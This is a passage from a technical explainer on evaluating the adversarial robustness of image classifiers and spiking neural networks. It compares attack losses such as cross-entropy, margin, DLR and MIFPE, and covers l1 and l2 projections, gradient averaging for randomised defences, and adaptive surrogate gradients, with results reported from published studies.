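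Liu and colleagues then looked for such cases systematically. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a common image network, PGD with cross-entropy failed on 190 images where Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded. PGD's failed images had an average cross-entropy 0.105 higher than the successful ones. Liu and colleagues reported that this problem occurred 1.5% to 3% of the time across their tests.

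The reverse also happens. On another network, 1.57% of all test images were broken only by the Carlini-Wagner attack, and 1.84% only by PGD. An evaluator who attacks with both losses and counts an image as broken if either succeeds therefore gets a tighter upper bound than either gives alone.

### The margin loss and DLR

Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, often called the CW loss, compares the two logits that decide the prediction:

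margin loss = −zₖ + max_{i≠k} zᵢ

This loss is negative when the correct class has the highest logit and positive when a wrong class does. For the two images in Liu and colleagues' example, it is −0.40 and 0.50, so it ranks them correctly. Because its gradient contains no probabilities, it avoids the saturation that affects cross-entropy.

The margin loss still grows in proportion to the logits. For ordinary factors this makes no difference to Auto-PGD under the l-infinity norm, because neither the sign of the gradient nor the comparison of one loss with another changes. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme factor could still mask the gradient, and they designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) to rule this out. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on, it is

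DLR = −(zₖ − max_{i≠k} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

A constant added to every logit cancels in both differences, and a positive constant multiplying every logit cancels in the ratio. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The table shows the values computed in single precision as these logits grow.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Weight on the correct class's gradient in cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
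|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.149 | −0.138 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 45, 27, 9, 0 | 0 | 0 | −18 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100, 0 | 0 | 0 | −200 | −0.5 |

DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the image correctly, and it becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) proves that both the margin loss and DLR are negative for correct classifications and zero or more for errors. The proof counts a tie as an error and sets DLR to zero when its denominator is zero.

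The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. At the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the margin loss weights the gradients of the first two logits by −1 and 1 and gives the others no weight. DLR weights the gradients of the first three by −0.125, 0.25 and −0.125. It therefore favours points where the second logit is close to the first while the third stays further below, which Croce and Hein describe as a bias towards changing the decision.

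The third logit is necessary because a denominator of z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ would make the loss equal to −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving nothing to maximise. DLR therefore needs at least three classes. For a network with two classes, the evaluator can use the margin loss instead.

### How the older losses compare

Croce and Hein ran PGD and Auto-PGD with all three losses on the 43 networks, using 100 iterations and five restarts. On one network, the margin loss gave a robust accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did, which means a weaker attack, and it never gave one more than 5 points lower. They conclude that DLR is the more stable choice. The averages differed less. With Auto-PGD, mean robust accuracy was 49.46% for the margin loss and 48.53% for DLR.

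The widest gap between the two losses was on a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang, where the best attack with the margin loss left 56.71% of the images correctly classified and the best attack with DLR left 35.15%. The main case where the margin loss did better was the network by Atzmon and colleagues, with about 40% of images still correctly classified, compared with more than 44% for DLR. Neither loss is always better, but an evaluator who tried only the margin loss would risk a much larger error than one who tried only DLR.

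Cross-entropy has the worst failures. On a network by Pang and colleagues, Auto-PGD measured a robust accuracy of 85.58% with cross-entropy and less than 1% with either the margin loss or DLR. But cross-entropy does well on many ordinary adversarially trained networks. On the released CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it gave 44.56%, while the margin loss and DLR gave about 45.6% and 46.0%. Under the l2 norm, the choice of loss made little difference on the networks that Croce and Hein tested.

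### Attacking one class at a time

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. With the margin loss or DLR, the attack mainly raises whichever wrong logit is currently highest, even though it may be impossible to make that class the model's prediction.

Suppose one pixel can move by up to 8 levels in either direction. The correct class's logit is 1.0 higher than class B's and 2.0 higher than class C's. Each level of darkening cuts the lead over B by 0.1 and extends the lead over C by 0.3, and brightening does the opposite. An untargeted attack that starts at the original image reduces the lead over B, because B has the highest logit among the wrong classes. It darkens the pixel by the full 8 levels and fails, because the correct class still leads B by 0.2 and C by 4.4. An attack aimed at C brightens the pixel and changes the prediction after 7 levels.

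A targeted attack fixes the wrong class t in advance. Croce and Hein adapt DLR for this purpose:

targeted DLR = −(zₖ − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

If the denominator were still z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, a target in third place would give a constant loss of −1. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this, but the targeted form then needs at least four classes. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the denominator is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and the loss is −0.44, −0.89 or −1.11 when the target is the second, third or fourth class.

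Croce and Hein ran the attack once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. An image counts as broken if any run causes an error. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The attack takes nine runs per image on both datasets.

They compared these runs with untargeted DLR and five random restarts. Outside MNIST, the targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases:

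| CIFAR-10 network | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Wang | 48.41% | 35.93% | −12.48 |
| Zhang and Xu | 49.40% | 37.54% | −11.86 |
| Ding and colleagues | 50.26% | 41.74% | −8.52 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 46.03% | 44.28% | −1.75 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 31.27% | 32.34% | +1.07 |

The only exception is the network in the last row. Its output is discontinuous, so gradients are a poor guide whatever the target. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, DLR is weaker than cross-entropy without targets but slightly stronger with them.

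The comparison slightly favours the targeted attack, because nine runs of 100 iterations take more computation than five. The extra computation is unlikely to explain a drop of 12 points, but it could account for some of the smallest differences.

On MNIST, the untargeted attack did better on six of nine networks, by up to 1.41 points, and the targeted attack did better on two. Croce and Hein don't explain this reversal. The number of random starts may be part of the reason, since the untargeted attack had five and the targeted attack had only one for each target class. They still chose the targeted version for AutoAttack, because Square Attack, a random search that is also part of AutoAttack, is stronger than both on MNIST.

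AutoAttack also contains one untargeted Auto-PGD run with cross-entropy, which Croce and Hein kept because the loss is widely used and works best on randomised defences. Other evaluations use different combinations under the same name. For example, *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an AutoAttack that uses the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. It is therefore worth checking which losses were used before comparing two AutoAttack scores.

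### Corrections for floating-point error

More recently, researchers have tried to keep cross-entropy's use of all the logits while avoiding its numerical problems. In 2023, Yu and Xu proposed a loss called MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It divides the logits by the gap between the two highest and then computes the ordinary cross-entropy. The attack treats the gap as a constant when it computes the gradient.

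For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the gap is 2 and the rescaled logits are (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0), which give a cross-entropy of 0.461. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the gap by 100, so the loss stays the same. MIFPE is therefore unaffected by the scale of the logits, as DLR is, but unlike DLR it takes the fourth class into account.

MIFPE always rescales the gap to 1. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ask which gap t would minimise the relative error. In an attack that hasn't yet succeeded, the useful part of the gradient has the weight (t/Δ) · (1 − pₖ), where Δ is the original gap and pₖ is the correct class's probability after rescaling. Raising t increases the first factor but pushes the second towards zero. Their version, T-MIFPE, recalculates the best t at every iteration. In the four-class example,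 the best t is about 1.08, which makes the weight only 0.3% larger than it is with t = 1.

Yu and colleagues compared the losses in PGD runs of 100 iterations, using momentum and a step size that falls along a cosine curve. The table shows the robust accuracy they measured on four CIFAR-10 networks at epsilon 8/255 and, for reference, the result from AutoAttack, which takes much more computation.

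| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 by Gowal and colleagues | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

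On all 15 CIFAR-10 networks in this l-infinity test, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy more than untargeted DLR did, by 0.5 to 5.0 points (median about 1). The largest difference was on the network by Atzmon and colleagues, where the simple margin loss did just as well as T-MIFPE. T-MIFPE beat MIFPE by at most 0.2 points on these networks and was slightly worse than MIFPE on two ImageNet networks.

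Floating-point error may not explain the whole improvement. Dividing by the gap also changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes, which could help on networks whose logits are too small for rounding to matter.

On the MMA-trained network in the last row of the table, T-MIFPE's figure is still more than 7 points above AutoAttack's, so a better untargeted loss doesn't close the gap. MMA training tries to increase each training image's distance from the decision boundary. The network by Ding and colleagues in the earlier table was trained the same way, and there the targeted runs alone lowered DLR's figure by 8.5 points. Trying several target classes probably matters more on such networks than refining the loss.

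### Losses based on probabilities

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, apply the margin to probabilities instead of logits:

probability margin = max_{i≠k} pᵢ − pₖ

The probability margin has the same sign as the ordinary margin, so it also separates errors from correct classifications. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one that lowers the correct class's probability and one that raises the strongest wrong class's probability. Each is weighted by the current probability of its class. Early in the search, when the correct class dominates, the attack therefore behaves much like one with ordinary cross-entropy. It concentrates more on the strongest wrong class as that class gains probability.

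Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. With both PGD and Auto-PGD, the loss gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss on every network. With Auto-PGD, robust accuracy was lower than with untargeted DLR by an average of about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on ImageNet. DLR was a weak baseline on ImageNet, where it beat cross-entropy on only three of the eleven networks.

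In Xie and colleagues' results, the new loss compares less favourably with MIFPE. With Auto-PGD, MIFPE gave the lower robust accuracy on 27 of the 29 networks. The two exceptions both combine the outputs of several classifiers, and on one of them the robust accuracy was more than 3 points higher with MIFPE. Xie and colleagues get their best results from a two-stage attack that maximises one of the two probability terms alone for the first 25 steps and the full margin for the other 75.

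The probability margin can also saturate. When the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) are multiplied by 100, the probabilities become exactly 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the gradient of the probability margin is zero, like that of cross-entropy. The probability margin may work well on top-ranked networks and still fail on one like Atzmon and colleagues'. If many gradient entries are zero, DLR or MIFPE is safer.

The SDM attack of Liu and colleagues also maximises differences between probabilities, but in stages. The first stage lowers the correct class's probability. The next four use a ratio loss to lower the second, third, fourth and fifth largest probabilities in turn, so that more of the total goes to the strongest wrong class. The standard configuration runs these five stages in order and may repeat the cycle.

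With 500 iterations under the l-infinity norm, SDM's success rate was 3.9 to 4.6 percentage points higher than Auto-PGD's, averaged over four defences for each combination of dataset and architecture. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With 100 iterations on six networks for the full ImageNet, SDM's average advantage was 1.24 points.

These figures probably overstate the gain over DLR. In this comparison, Auto-PGD's results are close to those of PGD with cross-entropy and more than 4 points behind the Carlini-Wagner attack on some networks. This suggests that Auto-PGD also maximised cross-entropy. Auto-PGD also had to split its 500 iterations into ten runs of 50, half the standard length. SDM's average advantage over the Carlini-Wagner attack was 1.8 points on the four CIFAR-10 defences with a ResNet-34.

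## Changing the attack for other norms, random networks and spiking networks

The standard Auto-PGD attack steps along the sign of the gradient and clips each pixel separately. These operations suit the l-infinity norm, but other norms need a different step and projection. The attack also computes each gradient with one backward pass, which doesn't give a usable gradient if the network's output is partly random or its neurons can only output 0 or 1. In those cases, the evaluator has to change how the attack computes the gradient.

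### The l2 norm

Under the l2 norm, the plain step follows the gradient scaled to length 1 instead of its sign:

z = P( xₜ + η · ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₂ )

The projection onto the ball around the original image x shrinks any change longer than epsilon:

P(x′) = x + (x′ − x) · min(1, ε / ‖x′ − x‖₂)

On the three-pixel linear network from the first section, the pixels start at 100, 3 and 250, and the slopes of the loss have the ratio 2 : −1 : −4. With a radius of 8 levels and a step size of 16, the first step changes the pixels by 7.0, −3.5 and −14.0. This step is twice as long as allowed, so the projection halves each change and the pixels end at 103.5, 1.3 and 243.0. The third pixel moves four times as far as the second, whereas a sign step would move them equally. The correct class still leads by 0.17, down from 2.0, so the attack fails. The attack succeeded in the l-infinity box with the same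 epsilon.

The momentum, the checkpoints and the rules for halving the step stay the same. Under the l-infinity norm, projecting onto the norm ball and then clipping to the valid range gives the exact projection onto their intersection, because the intersection of two boxes is another box. The result is only approximate under the l2 norm, but the usual radius of 0.5 is small enough that this matters little.

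The l2 version seems reliable on ordinary robust networks. Croce and Hein tested six networks with l2 defences, and on all six, targeted Auto-PGD alone gave the same robust accuracy as the full AutoAttack ensemble. The original evaluations also overestimated robustness by less than many l-infinity evaluations did. On the five CIFAR-10 networks, AutoAttack lowered the published figures by at most 3.9 points, and by less than 1.2 on four of them.

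### Why clipping goes wrong under the l1 norm

The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the numbers in the image. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 12, with pixels on the 0-to-1 scale. Within this limit, an attacker could change twelve numbers from 0 to 1, or change all 3,072 numbers by about one level out of 255.

Early l1 versions of PGD first projected the image onto the l1 ball and then clipped it to the valid range. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that this order wastes part of the attacker's budget, epsilon. The projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, stopping at zero, until the total is epsilon. If some of the remaining changes take pixels outside the valid range, clipping removes the excess and leaves the total below epsilon.

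Suppose an image has three pixels at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, epsilon is 1, and a step raises the pixels by 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5. The projection onto the ball subtracts 0.4 from each change. The first pixel would then rise by 0.6, but it can rise only 0.1 before it reaches 1.

| Stage | Pixel values | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 |
| After the step | 1.9, 1.0, 0.9 | 2.2 |
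| After projection onto the ball | 1.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| After clipping | 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact projection | 1.0, 0.85, 0.75 | 1.0 |

Clipping leaves half of the budget unused. The exact projection finds the nearest point that satisfies both limits. It also subtracts a common amount λ from every change, but it counts each change only up to the room that the pixel has left. If |uᵢ − xᵢ| is the size of the change that the step asks for and rᵢ is the room in that direction, λ solves

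Σᵢ max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, rᵢ)) = ε

In the example, the first pixel changes by the full 0.1 it has room for, and λ = 0.15 leaves changes of 0.55 and 0.35 for the others. If the changes already sum to epsilon or less at λ = 0, the attack only has to clip.

Croce and Hein prove that the approximate method never ends further from the original image than the exact one, and that it ends strictly nearer under fairly weak conditions, so it cannot reach some allowed images. The exact method sorts the pixels and takes time of order d log d for d inputs, the same order as projecting onto the ball alone. In tests on two CIFAR-10 networks, using the exact method improved almost every attack they tried, including the two older versions of PGD.

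The valid range also changes the best direction for a step. In an l1 ball with no such range, the steepest step would change only the pixel with the largest slope. When pixels must stay between 0 and 1, no single pixel can use up a budget of 12, so the best step moves the steepest pixel to its limit, then the next steepest, and so on until the budget runs out. A random pixel can move 0.5 on average before reaching its limit, so a budget of 12 covers a little over 24 pixels.

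### How l1-APGD sets its sparsity and step size

At each step, l1-APGD, the l1 version of Auto-PGD, sets both the step size η and the number t of input values to change. It picks the t values with the steepest slopes and moves each by η/t in the direction that raises the loss.

Steps that changed only 24 numbers would make slow progress in a run of 100 iterations. Croce and Hein therefore start by changing a fifth of the image's numbers, which is 614 for CIFAR-10. The initial step size is epsilon, which is 12 here, so the first step changes each of the 614 numbers by 12/614, or about 5 levels out of 255. After every 4% of the budget, the attack counts how many numbers in the best image found so far differ from the original, and divides this count by 1.5 to get how many numbers the next steps change. If 600 numbers differ, the next steps change 400. Towards the end of a run, the steps typically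 change about 24 numbers, although the attack has no rule that sets this number.

The attack updates the step size at the same iterations. If the new count is at least 95% of the previous one, the sparsity has settled, and the attack divides the step size by 1.5, with a minimum of ε/10. If the count has fallen by more than 5%, the attack resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best point. The reset lets the sparser steps explore different parts of the allowed set. The standard Auto-PGD schedule never increases the step size.

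The version that Croce and Hein recommend also searches outside the allowed set. It spends the first 30% of the iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε. Each time the radius shrinks, it projects the current result onto the smaller set and continues from there. The larger balls help because the images with the highest loss tend to lie on thin edges of the allowed set, which are hard to find from inside it but are in the interior of a larger ball. Only images from the final phase can count as successes, since earlier ones may exceed ε.

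### How far the l1 scores fell

Croce and Hein compared published l1 figures with their own on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at epsilon 12. The table gives results for l1-APGD with both cross-entropy and targeted DLR (five restarts each), for the l1 version of AutoAttack, and for five other attacks combined.

| Network | Published | l1-APGD | l1 AutoAttack | Five other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
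| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 51.9% | 51.9% | 51.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 46.8% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6% | 7.7% | 7.6% | 6.9% |
| Kim and colleagues (retrained) | 81.2% | 15.4% | 15.1% | 15.1% |

The first three networks were trained against attacks in several norms at once, and their scores fell by 3 to 7 points. The last two were trained against l-infinity attacks and lost most of their apparent l1 robustness. Croce and Hein couldn't obtain the original models for the last row, so they trained new ones with the published code.

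The other attacks reach similar figures when an evaluator combines them, so the large drops are due more to the original evaluations than to l1-APGD in particular. However, l1-APGD reaches such figures alone and with less computation. With 100 iterations and the cross-entropy loss, it left 13.1% of the images correctly classified on a network by Carmon and colleagues, against 19.7% for SLIDE, an older l1 form of PGD.

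An evaluator should be more careful when a network was trained with the same attack that is used to test it. Croce and Hein adversarially trained a network with 10-step l1-APGD and measured a robust accuracy of 60.3% with the l1 AutoAttack, the best score in their comparison. The other five attacks together gave a lower figure, 59.7%. Croce and Hein suspect that the network had overfitted slightly to the attack used in training.

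### Networks with random components

Some defences add noise to the network or transform the input at random. The same image then gives different logits and a different gradient on each pass. The attacker wants an image that the network misclassifies on average, but a single gradient describes only one random draw.

An attack on a random network can compute the gradient several times at the same point and average the results before taking each step, a method Athalye and colleagues call Expectation over Transformation. In AutoAttack's version for random networks, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients. Suppose the gradient for one pixel has a mean of 1 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single gradient has the right sign 63% of the time. The average of 20 has a standard deviation of 0.67 and the right sign 93% of the time. With 20 gradients per step, a 100-iteration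 run takes 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

Croce and Hein describe the averaging only for the step direction. Auto-PGD also compares loss values to set its step size and choose its best point. If each value comes from a single pass, a lucky draw can make a poor point look like the best one, so it is sensible to average the loss as well.

Counting an image as broken after a single error would confuse a random network's own noise with the effect of the attack. A network that misclassifies an unaltered image in one pass out of ten has an 88% chance of making at least one error in 20 passes. Croce and Hein instead report the average accuracy over five runs. When several attacks apply, they use the one with the best average result on each image.

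They also change the rest of the ensemble. They use the untargeted losses, with one run each, and drop the FAB attack because it returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random variation is likely to restore the correct prediction. Square Attack accepts a change only if it improves the loss on average over 20 forward passes.

Cross-entropy was the stronger loss in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on randomised defences, reducing robust accuracy by 0.6 to 5.4 points more than DLR did. They don't explain this. One possible reason is that DLR depends on which classes are second and third, and noise can change that order from one pass to the next, while the weights cross-entropy gives to the classes change gradually. Cross-entropy still has a problem with very large logits, so running both losses is safer.

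Two results from 2020 show how much the original evaluations could overestimate robustness. For En₅RN, an ensemble with a published robust accuracy of 51.5% at epsilon 8/255, AutoAttack measured 45.6%. For a defence by Yang and colleagues that includes adversarial training, the figure fell from 52.8% to 26.3%, on 1,000 test images. JEM-10 had the largest drop in the comparison, from 47.6% to 9.9%, but this isn't evidence about averaging, because the model's randomness had so little influence that Croce and Hein attacked a deterministic version and reused the resulting images.

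### Surrogate gradients for spiking networks

A spiking neural network imitates how biological neurons communicate. Each neuron adds up its inputs over several time steps into a total called the membrane potential. When the potential crosses a threshold, the neuron outputs a 1, called a spike, and resets. Otherwise it outputs 0. These networks interest developers because suitable hardware can run them with little energy.

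A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat elsewhere, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by this derivative at every neuron and so returns no gradient for the image. The rounding network in the first section has a similar problem, but here the jumps are in every layer, and the developers face the same problem when they train the network.

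They solve it with a surrogate gradient. The forward pass still uses the real spikes, but the backward pass replaces the missing derivative with a smooth bump centred on the threshold. A common choice comes from the arctangent function:

g(u) = α / (2 · (1 + (π·α·u/2)²))

Here u is the potential minus the threshold, and α controls how sharp the bump is. At α = 2, the surrogate derivative is 1 at the threshold and 0.09 at a distance of 1. At α = 10, it is 5 at the threshold and 0.02 at a distance of 1. A sharper bump approximates the real jump more closely, but it gives almost no gradient for neurons far from the threshold.

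A poor surrogate can make the attack fail, which makes the network appear more robust than it is. It can't produce a false success, because the attack checks every prediction with the real spikes. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) measured the surrogate's effect by running Auto-PGD with seven surrogates at epsilon 0.031, using only images that the network classified correctly. The table gives the share of those images on which the attack succeeded.

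| Network | Best surrogate | Worst surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% (arctangent) | 17.4% (fast sigmoid) |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training with generated images, CIFAR-10 | 56.0% (rectangle) | 34.1% (fast sigmoid) |
| VGG-11, HIRE training, CIFAR-100 | 95.9% (piecewise linear) | 26.2% (piecewise exponential) |
| SEW ResNet-18, ordinary training, ImageNet | 100% (arctangent, piecewise exponential) | 94.8% (rectangle) |

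The first network had no defence, yet an evaluator using the wrong surrogate would have concluded that it withstood more than four in five attacks. The apparent robustness of HIRE, a training method that adds noise to the input between time steps, also depends almost entirely on the surrogate. No surrogate shape was best everywhere. For example, the piecewise exponential was among the best on ImageNet but among the worst on CIFAR.

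Xu and colleagues also compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD. Both ran for 40 steps, and PGD used a step size of 0.01. With the arctangent surrogate, Auto-PGD raised the success rate from 38.0% to 55.4% on the ResNet-18 in the second row. On a CIFAR-10 network with another form of adversarial training, it raised the rate from 47.9% to 73.0%. On the HIRE network for CIFAR-100, where PGD already reached 95.0%, Auto-PGD added only 0.4 points.

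Many evaluators reuse the surrogate from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) reported that other shapes and parameters give stronger attacks. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, therefore run each attack with several surrogates in turn until one succeeds. This is a simple safeguard, but each run still uses one shape for all neurons.

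### Adapting the surrogate to each neuron

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG), which sets the sharpness separately for every neuron, time step and image and updates it during the attack.

They first measure how far the gradient has vanished at a distance |u| from the threshold. Their measure, G, is the area under the bump between −|u| and |u|. The total area is 1, so G is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far away from it. For the arctangent surrogate,

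G = (2/π) · arctan(π·α·|u|/2)

The aim is to make the bump as sharp as possible while keeping the average of G below a chosen limit A. Because G flattens out as the distance grows, its average can't exceed its value at the average distance. The attack can therefore set

α = ω / (average of |u|), with ω = (2/π) · tan(π·A/2)

With A = 0.87, ω is about 3.07. A neuron whose potential stays about 0.1 from its threshold gets a sharpness of 31, and one whose average distance is 1 gets 3.1. Both neurons have a usable gradient, and each surrogate is about as close to the real jump as the limit allows.

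The distances change as the attack alters the image, so the procedure repeats these steps at every iteration:

1. Run the network on the current image and record |u| for each neuron at each time step.
2. Update a running average M of |u|, with 90% of the weight on the old value.
3. Update a running average D of how far |u| deviates from M, with the same weights.
4. Set α = ω / (M + 1.5·D) and compute the gradient with these values.

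The deviation term lowers the sharpness for neurons whose potential fluctuates, which guards against underestimating the distance. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 86.33% without the term and 88.44% with it. Raising the term's weight from 1.5 to 3.5 increased the rate to 89.30%, so the published setting isn't the strongest.

Comparing surrogates of the same shape helps separate the effect of tuning from that of adaptation. Wang and colleagues trained this network with a triangular surrogate, and reusing it in the attack gave a success rate of 75.11%. The best single sharpness for a triangle gave 81.07%, and the adaptive version gave 89.53%, so adaptation added more than tuning did. With the arctangent shape, the adaptive version was 4.4 points better than the best single sharpness.

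ASSG isn't parameter-free in the way that Auto-PGD is. Wang and colleagues searched for the best limit A on each network, mostly between 0.82 and 0.90, and report the results at the best value. Tuning A this way is legitimate for an upper bound on robustness. According to their supplement, ASSG also took about 36% more time and 43% more memory than reusing the training surrogate.

### SA-PGD

Even with better surrogates, the gradients remain inaccurate, and Wang and colleagues found that PGD and Auto-PGD hadn't fully converged after hundreds of iterations. They therefore designed another way to take the step, called stable adaptive projected gradient descent (SA-PGD). With g as the gradient at the current image, each iteration computes

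mₜ = 0.5 · mₜ₋₁ + g / ‖g‖₁

vₜ = 0.8 · vₜ₋₁ + g² / ‖g²‖₁

sₜ = clip( η · mₜ / (√vₜ + ξ), −η, η )

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + sₜ )

The first line computes momentum. Dividing by the l1 norm prevents an iteration with an unusually large gradient from dominating the sum. The second line keeps a running total of the squared gradient for each pixel. The small constant ξ in the third line prevents division by zero.

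The third line uses these totals to give each pixel its own step length. A pixel's gradients add up in m if they keep the same size and sign. If the sign alternates, they largely cancel in m but not in v, because the squares are always positive. With the constants above, the steady pixel eventually moves three times as far as the alternating one. Auto-PGD's plain sign step would move both by the full η, even though the alternating gradient may be mostly noise.

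The clipping then limits every pixel's movement to η, and the projection keeps the image inside the l-infinity box. The value of η follows Auto-PGD's schedule, with the same checkpoints and halvings.

Anyone implementing these formulas should check the normalisation against the released code. If the l1 norm is a sum over all pixels, the first step moves each pixel by η · ‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁. For a CIFAR-10 gradient with 3,072 entries of equal size, this is only η/55, so the clipping would almost never take effect. With averages instead of sums, the first step reaches the clipping limit.

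Wang and colleagues ran the attacks for 100 iterations at epsilon 8/255. The table shows how success rates changed when they replaced the surrogate, the optimiser or both. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. CIFAR10-DVS contains event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Training surrogate, Auto-PGD | Training surrogate, SA-PGD | ASSG, Auto-PGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
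| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 75.38% | 75.11% | 84.06% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 66.27% | 66.24% | 75.91% | 79.56% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 88.22% | 88.26% | 91.60% | 93.19% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, adversarial training | 36.10% | 35.40% | 47.00% | 49.10% |

The surrogate matters more than the optimiser. SA-PGD makes almost no difference with the training surrogate, but adds 1.6 to 4.4 points on these networks when the gradients are better. An evaluator who already has Auto-PGD code can therefore get most of the improvement by changing only the backward pass.

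Wang and colleagues also compared optimisers at several budgets, always with ASSG. SA-PGD was the strongest at every budget, while PGD and an older momentum attack, MI-FGSM, were clearly weaker than Auto-PGD. A version based on Adam, a common training algorithm, beat Auto-PGD at small budgets but fell behind it at larger ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its lack of clipping. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of clipping, because the Adam version also uses different momentum constants and normalises the gradients differently.

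The number of iterations matters more for spiking networks than for ordinary ones. With ASSG and SA-PGD, the loss began to level off only near 1,000 iterations, so a 100-iteration score probably still overstates robustness. Short runs can also rank the surrogates wrongly. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun et al., 2025) proposed a surrogate that depends on the distribution of membrane potentials and reported a 100% success rate on ImageNet. In Wang and colleagues' 100-iteration Auto-PGD test on the first network in the table, that surrogate reached 69.31%, less than the training surrogate did. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons, which used 10 steps of PGD, favored surrogates that raise the loss quickly at the start.

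The largest correction was for a CIFAR-10 network of parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and learn their own thresholds. SA-PGD succeeded 78.62% of the time with the training surrogate and 98.56% with ASSG. The success rate was only 43.43% for HART, an earlier method whose derivation assumes a particular neuron model. ASSG needs only the distance from the threshold, so it applies more easily to other types of neuron.

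Some spiking networks are also random. Poisson encoding turns each pixel into a random train of spikes, and *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces neurons that fire with a certain probability. An attack on such a network needs both a surrogate and averaging. For Poisson encoding, Wang and colleagues averaged 10 gradients per iteration, holding the sharpness values fixed during the averaging so that the random draws would not change the surrogate. This was the only setting where HART stayed slightly ahead of ASSG, with success rates of 63.60% and 62.84% on CIFAR-10 after 50 iterations of SA-PGD.

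## Testing the adaptive schedule against a fixed step size

An iteration of Auto-PGD takes about as much computation as one of ordinary PGD, so an evaluator can compare them fairly by giving each the same number of iterations. On most robust networks, Auto-PGD then gives a lower robust accuracy, usually by a few tenths of a percentage point. Doldo and colleagues found the opposite on five of seven networks in 2025, but one of their Auto-PGD scores conflicts with two independent measurements.

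### Loss curves on four networks

Croce and Hein compared PGD with Auto-PGD on four robust networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with each of seven step sizes: 2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/100. This PGD had the same momentum as Auto-PGD, so the two attacks differed only in how they set the step size and in Auto-PGD's returns to the best point. They ran Auto-PGD separately with each of six budgets, from 25 to 1,000 iterations. PGD needed only one run per step size because a fixed step doesn't depend on the budget, so the first 100 iterations of a long run are also a complete 100-iteration attack.

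At every budget, Auto-PGD reached a higher average cross-entropy on 1,000 test images than any of the seven fixed step sizes. It also produced lower robust accuracy in almost every case.

Croce and Hein then removed momentum from PGD and repeated the test. PGD's loss fell considerably on MNIST but changed little on CIFAR-10, so momentum accounts for part of Auto-PGD's advantage over plain PGD on MNIST.

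### Forty-three networks at equal cost

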